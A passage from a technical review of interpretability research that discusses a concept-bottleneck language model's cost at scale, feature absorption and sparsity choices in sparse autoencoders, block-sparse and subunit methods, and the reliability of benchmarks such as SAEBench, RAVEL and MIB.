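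Madsen and colleagues say that the module avoids superposition because every concept has its own vector. But the module makes up about 4% of the parameters, which limits the hidden state to roughly 5,000 dimensions. The module's more than 33,000 concept vectors cannot all be perpendicular in that space, so changing one concept can affect others.

The model also did not respond to every concept for which it had a vector. After pretraining, Madsen and colleagues added concept vectors to the hidden states to steer the text towards 72 sampled concepts. About a third of the concepts never became active in the module at any strength, which the researchers attribute to the lack of such additions during training. Steering expressed the concept more strongly than naming it in the prompt (1.07 against 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 2), but produced lower-quality text (0.97 against 1.59). Training on added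 vectors, which was part of the second stage, raised the steering scores to 1.25 for concept expression and 1.06 for text quality.

### The price at scale

To measure the effect on capability, Madsen and colleagues trained small models with and without the concept module, over three orders of magnitude of compute. They fitted a power law to the lowest validation loss at each level of compute. For conventional left-to-right models, the exponent was −0.060 without the module and −0.070 with it. For diffusion models, it was −0.053 without the module and −0.072 with it. They conclude that the module causes a small penalty that stays constant with scale.

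The exponents support the claim that the penalty shrinks as models grow, but they don't give its size at 8 billion parameters. The module makes up about 89% of the parameters in a model with a 10-million-parameter backbone, and Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that this raises the loss of the smallest models and makes the curve look steeper. A fit to the small models predicted a loss of 2.61 nats for Steerling, and the actual loss was 2.72.

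At full size, the comparison is with other developers' models. The table gives average scores on seven benchmarks, before instruction tuning.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 |

Steerling scores about 6 points below the average of the other six models, which date from 2023 to early 2025 and used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. They also differ from Steerling in data and training method, so the gap could come from the concept module, the smaller amount of compute or other differences. LLaDA, also a diffusion model, is the closest match in design and scores 10 points higher. After instruction tuning, Steerling averaged 33.6 on a different set of six benchmarks, compared with 54.7 for LLaDA.

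The benchmark scores also don't account for the computation needed to produce the labels, which required running a separate encoder with 0.6 billion parameters over the whole training corpus. And Steerling avoids the full performance loss of a strict bottleneck because it keeps the residual. In a trial at about 1 billion parameters, Madsen and colleagues removed the residual so that every prediction had to pass through the known and unknown concepts. Performance fell so much that they restored the residual.

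## Sparse dictionaries and concepts that split across their features

A sparse autoencoder learns its own list of features from a trained network's activations, so it needs no concept labels. A concept spread thinly over hundreds of units might correspond to a single feature, but training does not require this and often favors splitting the concept across several features.

### How the dictionary works

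The encoder turns a layer's activation vector a into a longer list of feature activations f, and the decoder rebuilds the vector from that list:

f = ReLU(W_enc a + b_enc)

â = W_dec f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction. The rebuilt vector â is therefore a weighted sum of the active features' directions, plus a constant. The dictionary usually has many more features than the layer has units, so concepts that overlap in the layer can each have their own entry. The basic version is trained to minimise

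‖a − â‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second is an L1 penalty. Other versions replace the penalty with a top-k gate on the features. BatchTopK applies that limit to a whole batch, so some inputs can use more features than others, and JumpReLU zeroes any activation below a learned threshold. The average number of active features per input is called L0.

All these rules limit how many features fire on each input, but none directly limits how many features a concept uses. A concept could occupy a thousand features and still satisfy a strict limit if only one of them fired at a time. Zhang and colleagues' counting bound assumes that each concept uses a small set of features, but the training loss does not enforce this.

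### How fewer active features can spread a concept

Suppose every word that starts with L adds a vector v to the activations, and the word also adds u₁ if the L is lowercase or u₂ if it is uppercase. The three vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. Two dictionaries reconstruct these words perfectly:

| Feature directions | Active features per word | Features that carry "starts with L" |
|---|---|---|
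| v, u₁ and u₂ | 2 | 1 |
| v + u₁ and v + u₂ | 1 | 2 |

The second dictionary halves the number of active features by splitting the general concept in two. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found such a pair, one feature for lowercase L and one for uppercase L, in a dictionary for the small language model Gemma-2-2B. They regard this kind of splitting as fairly harmless, because both features are easy to identify and a probe can combine them.

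Absorption is harder to notice. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and t the direction for the word "short", so t always occurs with s. If s and t have separate features, the word activates both. If the second feature's direction is s + t, that feature alone can reconstruct the word, provided the encoder stops the first feature from firing on "short". The "starts with S" feature then misses "short", and someone looking only at the words it does fire on would not guess this exception.

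Chanin and colleagues prove that an L1 penalty rewards this. They let δ measure the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1. On the word "short", the two features have activations of 1 − δ and 1, and their directions are s and t + δs. The reconstruction is

(1 − δ)s + t + δs = s + t

so it is perfect for every δ. The total activation on that word is 2 − δ, which is lowest when absorption is complete. If the general concept is present on 25% of inputs and the specific one on 5%, full absorption lowers the average activation from 0.30 to 0.25. The proof allows the absorbing feature's direction to grow longer, but the penalty still falls, to 0.27, if every direction must have length 1.

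In a toy model with these frequencies, the autoencoder recovered all four concepts when they occurred independently. Absorption appeared when a specific concept occurred only alongside a more general one. Absorption was weaker when the specific concept occurred without the general one 5% of the time. In that case, the general feature fired at 0.67 instead of 1 when both concepts were present.

### Absorption in language models

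Chanin and colleagues tested for absorption with a spelling task, because a word's first letter is known with certainty. They used Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, and trained a probe for each letter on the model's activations. No autoencoder had single features that identified first letters as well as the probes did. In autoencoders with few active features per input, the letter features were usually right when they fired but missed many words. The letter features missed fewer words in autoencoders with many active features, but they also fired wrongly more often.

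One feature in layer 3 identified words starting with S with an F1 of 0.81, but it did not fire on "short". A feature for variants of that word fired instead. Its direction was only about a fifth as similar to the probe's as the main feature's was, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount along the "starts with S" direction. Ablating it had by far the largest effect on the model's spelling of the word. After the researchers removed the probe's direction from the feature, ablating it no longer had a significant effect. This is good evidence that the model was using the absorbed letter information and that the probe was not merely detecting a correlate.

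The candidates for absorption were words that the probe classified correctly but on which all of a letter's main features were inactive. A candidate counted as absorption if one other feature had a much larger effect on spelling than the rest and pointed at least slightly along the probe's direction. The absorption rate is the number of absorption cases divided by the number of words the probe correctly detects. It rose as dictionaries became sparser or wider. Absorption also appeared in autoencoders for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, including ones with a top-k rule.

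The absorption rate is probably an underestimate, since it excludes words where several features share the absorbed concept or the main feature still fires weakly. It also can't be measured beyond layer 17 of Gemma, because by then the model has moved the letter information to a later position in the text. First letters form an unusually strict hierarchy, so the rates may not hold for looser concepts. Deleting the "starts with S" feature leaves the concept intact in every word where absorption occurs.

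### When the limit is too tight

A tight limit can also mix concepts that just tend to occur together. Suppose concept B is present on 60% of inputs with concept A and on 20% of inputs without it, and the limit is strict enough that B's own feature never fires. The decoder's constant can supply 0.2 of B on every input. When A is present, the best guess for B is 0.6, so adding 0.4 of B to A's direction lowers the squared error on those inputs from 0.40 to 0.24. If B instead never occurs with A, the best addition is −0.2 of B.

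Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, produced both effects in a toy model with five concepts, an average of two of which were present at a time. One concept was correlated with the other four. The autoencoder learned every concept correctly with L0 set to 2, but with L0 set to 1.8, the features for those four concepts each gained a component of the correlated one, positive or negative depending on the sign of the correlation. Training had moved this second autoencoder away from the correct dictionary, which was its starting point.

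They then built a model with 50 concepts, of which 11 were present on average. At an L0 of 18, the autoencoder still learned many features correctly, but at an L0 of 5, every feature was a mixture. The mixed dictionary had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary under the same limit. Researchers often compare autoencoders by their reconstruction error at a given sparsity, which here would lead them to reject the correct dictionary. Starting with a loose limit and tightening it to 11 gave the correct features, while starting at 2 and loosening it left many of them wrong.

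Nobody knows the correct L0 for a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used probes to look for it indirectly. They trained autoencoders with 32,768 features on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B and tested sparse probes on more than 100 tasks. Probe performance peaked at an L0 of around 200, whereas many public autoencoders have an L0 below 100.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also propose a measure that needs no labels, the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of feature directions. Mixed features share components, which raises their similarity. In the toy models, the average was lowest at the correct L0, but in one Gemma layer it was nearly constant over a wide range of L0 values. They therefore recommend the measure mainly for ruling out L0 values that are clearly too low.

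There may be no single best L0. In the spelling task, features for first letters were clearest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in Gemma's earlier layers and 50 to 100 in later ones, though results varied by letter. That task scored one feature per letter, while the later probes could combine several. At an L0 of 750, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw signs that the limit was too loose for some features and too tight for others.

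### What tighter sparsity buys

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, measured whether dictionary features separate concepts better than the units of the original model. For each feature or unit, they compared the distributions of its activations for k concepts using

√((H(average distribution) − average H) / log₂ k)

where H is the entropy. The score is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. The table gives the average over all units or features in layer 25 of Gemma-2-2B.

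| Dataset | Original units | 16,000 features, 116 active | 65,000 features, 93 active |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.259 | 0.364 | 0.392 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 0.183 | 0.386 | 0.219 |
| AG News (topics) | 0.339 | 0.649 | 0.692 |
| DBpedia (14 categories) | 0.405 | 0.621 | 0.680 |
| Emotions | 0.296 | 0.431 | 0.427 |

Both dictionaries scored higher than the original units on every dataset. Separability usually rose further as sparsity increased, but reducing the number of active features from 116 to 55 on SST-2 lowered the score by 18%, and reducing it from 48 to 15 on IMDB lowered the score by 11.5%. Classification F1 generally fell as sparsity increased, but on SST-2 it rose by 16.7% between 93 and 48 active features, a large enough exception to suggest that the relationship is noisy.

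The score is biased towards sparse features, because any feature that fires for only one concept gets a 1. A feature that fires on a single review would get a 1 whatever it responds to. The score also cannot detect splitting. If "positive review" were divided among a hundred features that each fired only on positive reviews, each would get a 1.

Evidence from vision models also points to an intermediate level of sparsity. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) compared sparse autoencoders with concept bottlenecks trained on the same networks. A dictionary's concept cone is the set of vectors it can build from its directions using non-negative weights. Coverage measures how much of the bottleneck's concept directions the autoencoder can rebuild this way with few features. Geometric alignment measures how closely each feature matches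 some bottleneck concept.

Allowing more active features made concepts easier to rebuild from several features (higher coverage) but harder to find on a single one (lower alignment). Rocchi and colleagues found the best balance at intermediate sparsity, with about twice as many features as the layer has dimensions. The exact optimum depends on the weight given to each measure. Coverage alone is a poor guide, since a random dictionary had a coverage of 0.65 on bird photographs with a ResNet-50 network, compared with 0.25 for a trained one.

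### Letting a concept fill a block

Some concepts, such as an angle, need two dimensions, so a single feature cannot represent them at any level of sparsity. Suppose an autoencoder can activate only one feature for each angle, with a non-negative activation, and its features point in evenly spaced directions around the circle. The largest squared error is 0.5 with four features, 0.15 with eight and 0.04 with sixteen. Training therefore favors dividing one concept among many features, each covering a narrow range of angles.

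Block-sparse featurizers avoid this by limiting the number of active groups. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, divide the feature activations z into G blocks of b numbers each, which may be negative. They reconstruct the activation vector x by minimising

‖x − zD‖², with at most k non-zero blocks

where D contains the directions. One version computes z with a linear encoder and keeps the k blocks with the greatest length ‖z_g‖. Another uses the same selection rule but reuses the decoder's directions in the encoder and keeps the directions within each block perpendicular. The third replaces the hard limit with a group lasso penalty and shrinks each block by the factor max(0, 1 − θ/‖z_g‖), where θ is a threshold. All three depend on a block only through its length, so rotating its coordinates changes nothing. An angle can fill one two-dimensional block with no error.

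In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun first tested the method on artificial data made by adding together a few known shapes, such as circles, spheres and lines. The blocks recovered 93 to 97% of the variance in each shape's contribution on average, compared with about 53% for a top-k autoencoder. Part of that gap is unavoidable when the test compares one feature with a whole block, but they report that blocks still do better when the autoencoder may use as many of its best features as a block has dimensions. The data followed the method's assumptions, so the test shows only that the method works when those assumptions hold.

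For DINOv3, a vision model whose true concepts are unknown, the comparison measured how many bits each method needed to describe the activations to a fixed accuracy. The total includes the bits needed to identify the active features, their values, the remaining error and a share of the dictionary. Identifying blocks takes fewer bits than identifying single features. Choosing 16 features out of 4,096 takes about 148 bits, while choosing 4 blocks of four features out of 1,024 blocks takes about 35. But larger blocks require more values, and the total was lowest with two to four dimensions per block. When blocks could have up to 16 dimensions, they used about three on average.

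Blocks also identified ImageNet classes better than single autoencoder features did at every k tested. The comparison is uneven, though, because k counts blocks, so the block code had several times as many active numbers at the same k.

The clearest example of a split concept being reunited is curve orientation in InceptionV1, an older image classifier with units that detect curves at particular orientations. Sparse autoencoder features cover orientations that those units miss, but each feature still covers only a narrow range. A single block stayed active across all orientations, and three periodic patterns accounted for 89% of its variance.

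The block size limits how many dimensions a concept can fill within one block, but a concept can still occupy several blocks, and a block may use only one dimension. The incentive for absorption also remains. If "starts with S" and "short" have separate blocks, the word "short" activates both, and merging "starts with S" into the "short" block reduces the number of active blocks to one. These results all come from vision models, and Fel, Kowal and Byun doubt that block sparsity suits every domain.

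### Splitting a unit without changing the network

Sparse autoencoders lose information because their reconstructions are imperfect. In *DUNE*, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) avoid this loss by dividing each unit's incoming weights among several subunits. They collect the inputs that activate a unit most strongly and calculate how much each unit in the previous layer contributed. They then cluster these contributions and create one subunit for each cluster. If an earlier unit matters mainly to one cluster, its whole weight goes to that cluster's subunit. If no cluster or group of clusters clearly dominates, all the subunits share the weight equally.

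For example, suppose a unit responds to dogs and violins, with weights of 3 from a dog detector, 2 from a violin detector and 1 from a texture detector. Its two subunits have weights of (3, 0, 0.5) and (0, 2, 0.5) from the same detectors. An image that activates only the dog and texture detectors, each at 1, gives the subunits values of 3.5 and 0.5, which add up to the original unit's value of 4.

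The table compares DUNE with several sparse autoencoders on DINOv2, an earlier vision model. Coherence measures how similar the inputs are that activate a feature most strongly, and predictability measures how well a single concept predicts the feature's activation over the whole dataset. R² is the fraction of variance in the original activations that the method reconstructs.

| Method | Coherence | Predictability | Classification accuracy | R² |
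|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 36.2 | 10.5 | 84.3% | 100% |
| JumpReLU autoencoder | 22.6 | 8.1 | 84.3% | 99.97% |
| Top-k autoencoder | 47.6 | 26.7 | 82.2% | 88.6% |
| Archetypal autoencoder | 51.6 | 33.0 | 81.3% | 84.8% |
| Matching Pursuit autoencoder | 56.9 | 31.8 | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 34.1 | 84.3% | 100% |

DUNE loses no performance because its subunits always add up to the original unit before the next step of the computation. Even a random division of the weights would do this, so the perfect R² is not evidence that the subunits are meaningful. That evidence has to come from the other measures. DUNE's large lead in coherence is partly expected, because it forms subunits by grouping each unit's strongest inputs. Predictability is a fairer test, and DUNE leads the best autoencoder on it by only about one point.

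The guarantee also no longer holds once a subunit is edited. Bağcı and colleagues tested the effect of edits separately by suppressing subunits in LLaVA-OneVision, a model that describes images. When they removed a concept such as "cake" from a caption, editing subunits preserved more of the other content than editing the original units or autoencoder features did.

DUNE works on linear layers and 1×1 convolutions, and has not yet been extended to attention heads. Its subunits are not sparsely active, so a person reading the layer has many more values to inspect than with a sparse autoencoder. It also treats each unit separately, so a concept spread over 400 units may end up on 400 subunits. Removing the duplicates would reduce that spread, but the subunits would no longer add up exactly to the original units.

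## Testing whether a constraint worked

A penalty can fall to its target even when the concept can still be read from other units, or when the permitted units (those the constraint allows to carry the concept) also carry other concepts. The table lists five tests that rule out problems like these, in the order to run them.

| Test | What a pass shows | How a pass can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A probe can read the concept from the permitted units | The information is there | The probe may have memorised examples or read a correlated property |
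| A newly trained probe cannot read it from the other units | Probes of that type find nothing there | A more flexible probe might |
| Removing the permitted units removes the behaviour, and removing the others does not | The network depends on the permitted units | Part of the concept may remain, or backups may hide the role of other units |
| Other concepts survive the removal | The units serve mainly this concept | Concepts that nobody tested may suffer |
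| The results hold for new seeds and new data | They are not an accident of one run | The new data may contain the same misleading correlations |

Testing a dispersion constraint also requires leaving out each permitted unit in turn and retraining the probe on the rest. Duplicate units pass this check too, and detecting them requires data in which the possible cues don't always occur together, such as unripe bananas and lemons.

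### An invented case

Suppose a designer trains a network with a penalty meant to confine the concept "is a verb" to four of the 512 units in a layer. Half the test words are verbs, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. All the numbers here are invented.

| Probe | Accuracy without the constraint | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| New probe on the four permitted units | 68% | 95% |
| Probe trained on all units, with those four masked | 96% | 61% |
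| New probe on the other 508 units | 97% | 94% |

The concept passes the first test because a probe can read it from the four units, but it fails the second because a new probe can still read it from the other 508. The constraint created a strong copy of the concept in the four units and left the original in place. The masked probe would not have revealed this, because masking hides the remaining copy, as it did in the tests by Dalvi and colleagues.

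A penalty on shares can produce this result. Suppose the squared loadings outside the four units stay at 1 in total throughout training, while those on the four units grow to 19. The outside share then falls to 1/20, or 5%, although the outside units carry as much information as before.

A constraint can succeed without bringing the last row down to 50%. If other concepts in the layer predict "is a verb" with 60% accuracy, a probe on the remaining units may reach 60% even if those units don't encode the concept directly. A fairer target is the accuracy of a classifier trained to predict "is a verb" from the labels of those other concepts.

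A probe can also score low when the units do encode the concept. Suppose two units each take the value 1 or −1 at random, and the concept is present whenever their signs match. A linear probe on the two units scores 50%, while a small non-linear probe can score 100%. The second test therefore needs both kinds of probe. Searching rotated axes, as Leavitt and Morcos did, would not find this code.

A flexible probe can also memorise words, so it needs a control task like the random word labels that Durrani and colleagues used. If the probe on the 508 units scored 94% on verbs and 90% on random labels, most of its accuracy could come from recognising words. Testing the probe on words absent from its training data also helps guard against this.

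### What removing units shows

A behaviour can disappear while most of the concept remains. Zeroing one unit in the four-unit example leaves a weighted sum of 0.75. If a later layer responds only to sums above 0.8, the behaviour stops, but a new probe or further training can still use the remaining three-quarters of the concept.

Backup units cause the opposite error, making relevant units look irrelevant. If two units outside the permitted set are duplicates, zeroing either one alone may change nothing, but zeroing both may reveal that the network uses them. A test therefore needs to zero the units outside the permitted set as a group as well as one at a time.

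*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) points out that zeroing features is a harder test of whether a concept is confined to them than pushing them up. Changing a few important features can alter behaviour even when many others also carry the concept, but zeroing eliminates the concept's influence only if the researcher has found every feature that carries it. Zero may also be an unusual value for a unit, so zeroing may cause damage that has little to do with the concept. Zeroing a random set of the same size helps to separate this damage from the effect of removing the concept.

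A test should also measure the effect on other concepts, because removing one can remove another, as happened with red and cyan. Fereidouni and colleagues compared the 50 units with the highest average activation for each AG News topic. About 30% of all the units selected in the original Gemma-2-2B were common to all four topics, compared with about 10% in a dictionary of 16,000 features. Zeroing these shared units to remove one topic also affects the others. Suppressing only the activations typical of the target concept usually removed it more effectively than zeroing whole units, and did less damage to other concepts.

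### Four concepts with known labels

Checking other concepts is easiest when every example has several labels. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences from a grammar and labelled each for voice, tense, sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They used 382,459 sentences for training and 1,007 for testing, with activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They could also control how often two values, such as "science" and "positive", occurred together.

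One study compared supervised linear probes with four kinds of sparse autoencoder: ReLU, top-k, SpADE and sparse shift autoencoders. SpADE makes weaker assumptions about the shape of concepts, and sparse shift autoencoders learn from the difference between two inputs' activations. The baselines were the original units, a randomly initialised autoencoder and public autoencoders trained on ordinary text.

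Each concept value was matched to the feature whose activation correlated with it most strongly. Probes did much better than any autoencoder until the correlation between "science" and "positive" reached 0.9. Top-k and sparse shift autoencoders were the best of the unsupervised methods. In every autoencoder, most features were informative about only one concept, but completeness was low, meaning that concepts were spread over many features.

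The curves for k-limited probes give a more direct count of how many features a probe needs. With most of the autoencoders, performance levelled off at about ten features. Probes on Gemma's original units needed more dimensions than that. A single autoencoder feature was often not enough, even for concepts as simple as tense.

The ReLU autoencoders showed no levelling off between 10 and 50 features. But about half of their features were active on a typical input, compared with 2.4% for top-k in Pythia and 0.6% in Gemma, so this is weak evidence about ReLU autoencoders under a stronger sparsity penalty. The ReLU version in Gemma also had higher fidelity, explaining about 99% of the variance in the activations, compared with 78% for the top-k version.

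Mueller and colleagues then steered the model by setting the best feature for one concept value to five times its maximum activation. They added back the autoencoder's reconstruction error so that only the steering could change the result. They used a linear probe on the final layer to measure the change in each concept value's log-odds. Selectivity is the size of the effect on the target divided by the summed sizes of the effects on the other concepts. Independence is the same effect divided by the summed effects that the other concepts' features have on the target. The table gives averages for a training correlation of 0.1.

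| Autoencoder | Selectivity, Pythia | Selectivity, Gemma | Independence, Pythia | Independence, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Top-k | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Sparse shift | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.50 |

A selectivity of 1 means that the intended effect equals all the unintended effects combined, so the score tends to fall as researchers test more concepts. For a domain value, the other three concepts have seven values in total, so a selectivity of 0.45 means the average unintended effect is about a third of the intended one, which is still substantial. Choosing features by their estimated effect on the final probe, instead of by correlation, made the effects larger but selectivity slightly worse.

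When the researchers steered two features at once, the change was almost exactly the sum of the two separate changes, with an R² of at least 0.98 in every case, so the side effects did not come from interactions between features. Effects can add exactly even when each feature affects more than one concept. For example, if one feature raises "science" by 3 and "positive" by 1, and another raises "science" by 1 and "positive" by 3, steering both raises each concept by 4.

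Some of this additivity follows from the set-up. The sparse shift autoencoders operated on the final layer, where the measuring probe is linear, so two edits there should add up whatever the features mean. For the other autoencoders, which operated on a middle layer, the additivity is a real finding. The side effects matter more for anyone using a constraint to control a model, because the correlational scores did not reveal them. They were observed with four categorical concepts in artificial sentences and three training seeds, so it is unclear how common they are in ordinary text.

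### SAEBench and RAVEL

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 sparse autoencoders and scored them on eight measures, five of which concern how concepts are spread. These five include an absorption score and the accuracy of a probe limited to one, two or five features. A probe on the same number of residual-stream units scored 0.65, and all the autoencoders clearly beat it. That baseline is easy to beat because the residual stream has no privileged basis.

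RAVEL, which Huang and colleagues developed in 2024, tests whether an edit can change one attribute of an entity and leave the rest alone. For example, the evaluator encodes "Paris" and "Tokyo" with the autoencoder and trains a mask to choose which feature values to copy from Tokyo to Paris. The model should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. The score averages how often the intended change succeeds and how often the other attributes stay the same. It does not count the features in the mask, so a concept spread across many features can still score well.

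Two other measures zero a limited number of features. Spurious correlation removal starts with a probe that has learned a misleading cue, such as gender when the task is to identify a profession, and tests whether zeroing the features for that cue corrects the probe. Targeted probe perturbation zeroes the features for one class and compares how much accuracy that class's probe loses with how much the other classes' probes lose. Because both measures reuse the original probe, they, like the masked probe in the invented case, can miss information that a new probe would find.

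Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn general and specific features at several levels, did best on most of these measures, although they reconstructed activations slightly less well than some other designs. In most of the other designs, wider dictionaries made it harder to remove spurious correlations with a fixed number of features. No sparsity level was best on every measure, but 50 to 150 active features was a reasonable compromise.

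A later audit casts doubt on part of that ranking. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) evaluated one autoencoder five times with different random seeds and calculated how much two single scores must differ for the difference to be reliable.

| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| One-feature probe, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| One-feature probe, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
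| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, intended change only | 0.676 | 0.075 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 features | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.083 |

Chanin also checked the probing and zeroing measures on artificial activations whose true features are known. Limited probes ranked autoencoders reasonably well, but at k = 16 nearly all of them scored above 0.99 on single features, so the scores barely distinguished them. Scores on targeted probe perturbation with ten features barely correlated with how well an autoencoder had recovered the true directions. Spurious correlation removal gave a perfect dictionary a lower score than 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 features, scores on both measures fell as training progressed.

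Chanin recommends avoiding both zeroing measures. The idea behind them is sound, but SAEBench's results on them are weak evidence that a concept is represented by few features. The audit also shows that one run is not enough to compare similar designs. Among four similar Matryoshka designs, a different one scored best with each of three training seeds on several measures, including the one-feature probe on five datasets.

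### Random baselines

A high score is weak evidence that a constraint worked if a random alternative scores as well. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders with some weights fixed at random values. One version froze the encoder and another froze the decoder's feature directions. A "soft-frozen" version let each direction move but kept its cosine similarity to its starting point at 0.8 or above. The table shows results for BatchTopK autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B.

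| Version | One-feature probe, 225 active features | RAVEL, 160 or more active features |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.70 | 0.72 to 0.74 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.70 | 0.57 to 0.62 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.65 | 0.63 (at 160) |

The probe result is more worrying because, with 73,728 features to choose from, some will match a concept by chance. A good one-feature probe therefore does not show that the model learned the concept in training. On RAVEL, however, the fully frozen versions differ from the trained one by far more than the noise that Chanin measured.

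The soft-frozen version matched full training on RAVEL and reached 0.78 at 320 active features, but it is not an ordinary random baseline. A cosine similarity of 0.8 with the random starting direction leaves up to 36% of a direction's squared length to be learned, which is a lot in a space where random directions are nearly perpendicular. The soft-frozen version's success suggests that random directions with limited adjustments are enough for these tests, but it doesn't show that unadjusted ones are.

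Good reconstruction also doesn't prove that a constraint worked. On artificial data with 3,200 known features of very unequal frequency, Korznikov and colleagues found that three of four designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the features while explaining about 71% of the variance. The fourth, a plain top-k autoencoder, recovered 43%. In *SynthSAEBench*, which uses more realistic artificial data, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) report that Matching Pursuit autoencoders improved their reconstructions by exploiting noise from superposition, without learning the true features.

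### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Replacing an activation with its value on another input avoids unnatural zeros. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) uses such swaps to test whether a set of units or directions encodes a particular variable. To locate the carried 1 in 17 + 25, they run the model on 30 + 47, which has no carry in the units column, and copy the candidate features' values from that run into the run on 17 + 25. If those features encode the carry and nothing else, the answer should change from 42 to 32. The score is the percentage of swaps that give the predicted output.

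Distributed alignment search, which learns directions using labelled swaps, did best overall. For the answer to easy science questions in Gemma-2-2B, it averaged 88% across layers, compared with 82% for a selection of the original units and 70% for autoencoder features. For the carry in Llama-3.1-8B, it averaged 54% and reached only 65% at the best layer. The model may not use a carry as the hypothesis assumes. As with RAVEL, the score does not account for how many units or directions a method needed.

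The benchmark's other half does account for size. It keeps between 0.1% and 100% of the network's connections, swaps the activations on the rest, and measures

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full) − m(empty))

where m is the model's preference for the correct answer over the alternative. The area between this curve and 1 summarises the result, with 0 being best. Random circuits scored about 0.7, while the best methods scored between 0.01 and 0.03 on a task about identifying people in a sentence. This measures how many connections a task needs, not how many units carry a concept, but a curve with a random control would suit both.

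Ranking connections by ablating them one at a time did not always give the best circuits, even though it took much more computation. The researchers used fewer examples for that method, but they also suggest that the effects of single ablations may not predict the effect of removing several connections together.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports improvements from an open competition on the same benchmark. One team located variables substantially better with non-linear projections, which is a reason to include a non-linear probe when checking the units outside the permitted set. Another team resampled the training data and discarded connections whose estimated effect changed sign, and the remaining circuits were among the most faithful. Both SAEBench and this benchmark use models from 2024 or earlier, so their scores may not hold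 for current models.

### Comparing what constraints cost

Researchers can compare two constraints only if they apply them to the same model, with the same data and training budget, and measure fidelity the same way. They should also test each constraint at several penalty strengths, including zero, and plot fidelity against the spread actually reached, because two penalties with the same coefficient can restrict a network to very different degrees. Karvonen and colleagues similarly recommend testing autoencoders at several sparsity levels with directly comparable baselines.

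The fidelity measure itself can hide a loss. SAEBench uses

loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H − H₀)

where H is the model's original language-modelling loss, H* is the loss with reconstructed activations and H₀ is the loss with those activations set to zero. Suppose H is 2.5 nats and H* is 2.6. If zeroing the layer raises the loss to 12.5, the score is 99%. If zeroing raises it only to 3.5, the score is 90%, although the model has lost the same 0.1 nats. Reporting the raw losses as well avoids this.

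Measured against these rules, the main published comparisons have different gaps.

| Study | Fidelity measure | Settings compared | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leavitt and Morcos | Test accuracy | Many penalty strengths and none, 20 seeds each | Number of units per class |
| Dalvi and colleagues | Probe accuracy | Six non-zero values of each coefficient, and zero | Number of units at each setting |
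| Elhage and colleagues, on SoLU | Language-modelling loss | With and without, at several model sizes | Intermediate strengths |
| Gao and colleagues, on sparse weights | Pretraining loss | Several levels of sparsity and a dense model | Number of units per concept |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Loss recovered | Many sparsity levels on the same activations | Loss as a function of features per concept |
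| Ranjbar and colleagues | Macro-F1 | Penalties on or off, five runs each | Intermediate strengths |
| Madsen and colleagues | Validation loss | With and without, in small models | A matched model at 8 billion parameters |

Leavitt and Morcos come closest to meeting the full standard, but they studied selectivity rather than spread. None of these studies plots fidelity against the measured spread of a named concept, so their figures cannot show how much accuracy a network would lose if a concept had to occupy four units instead of one or four hundred.
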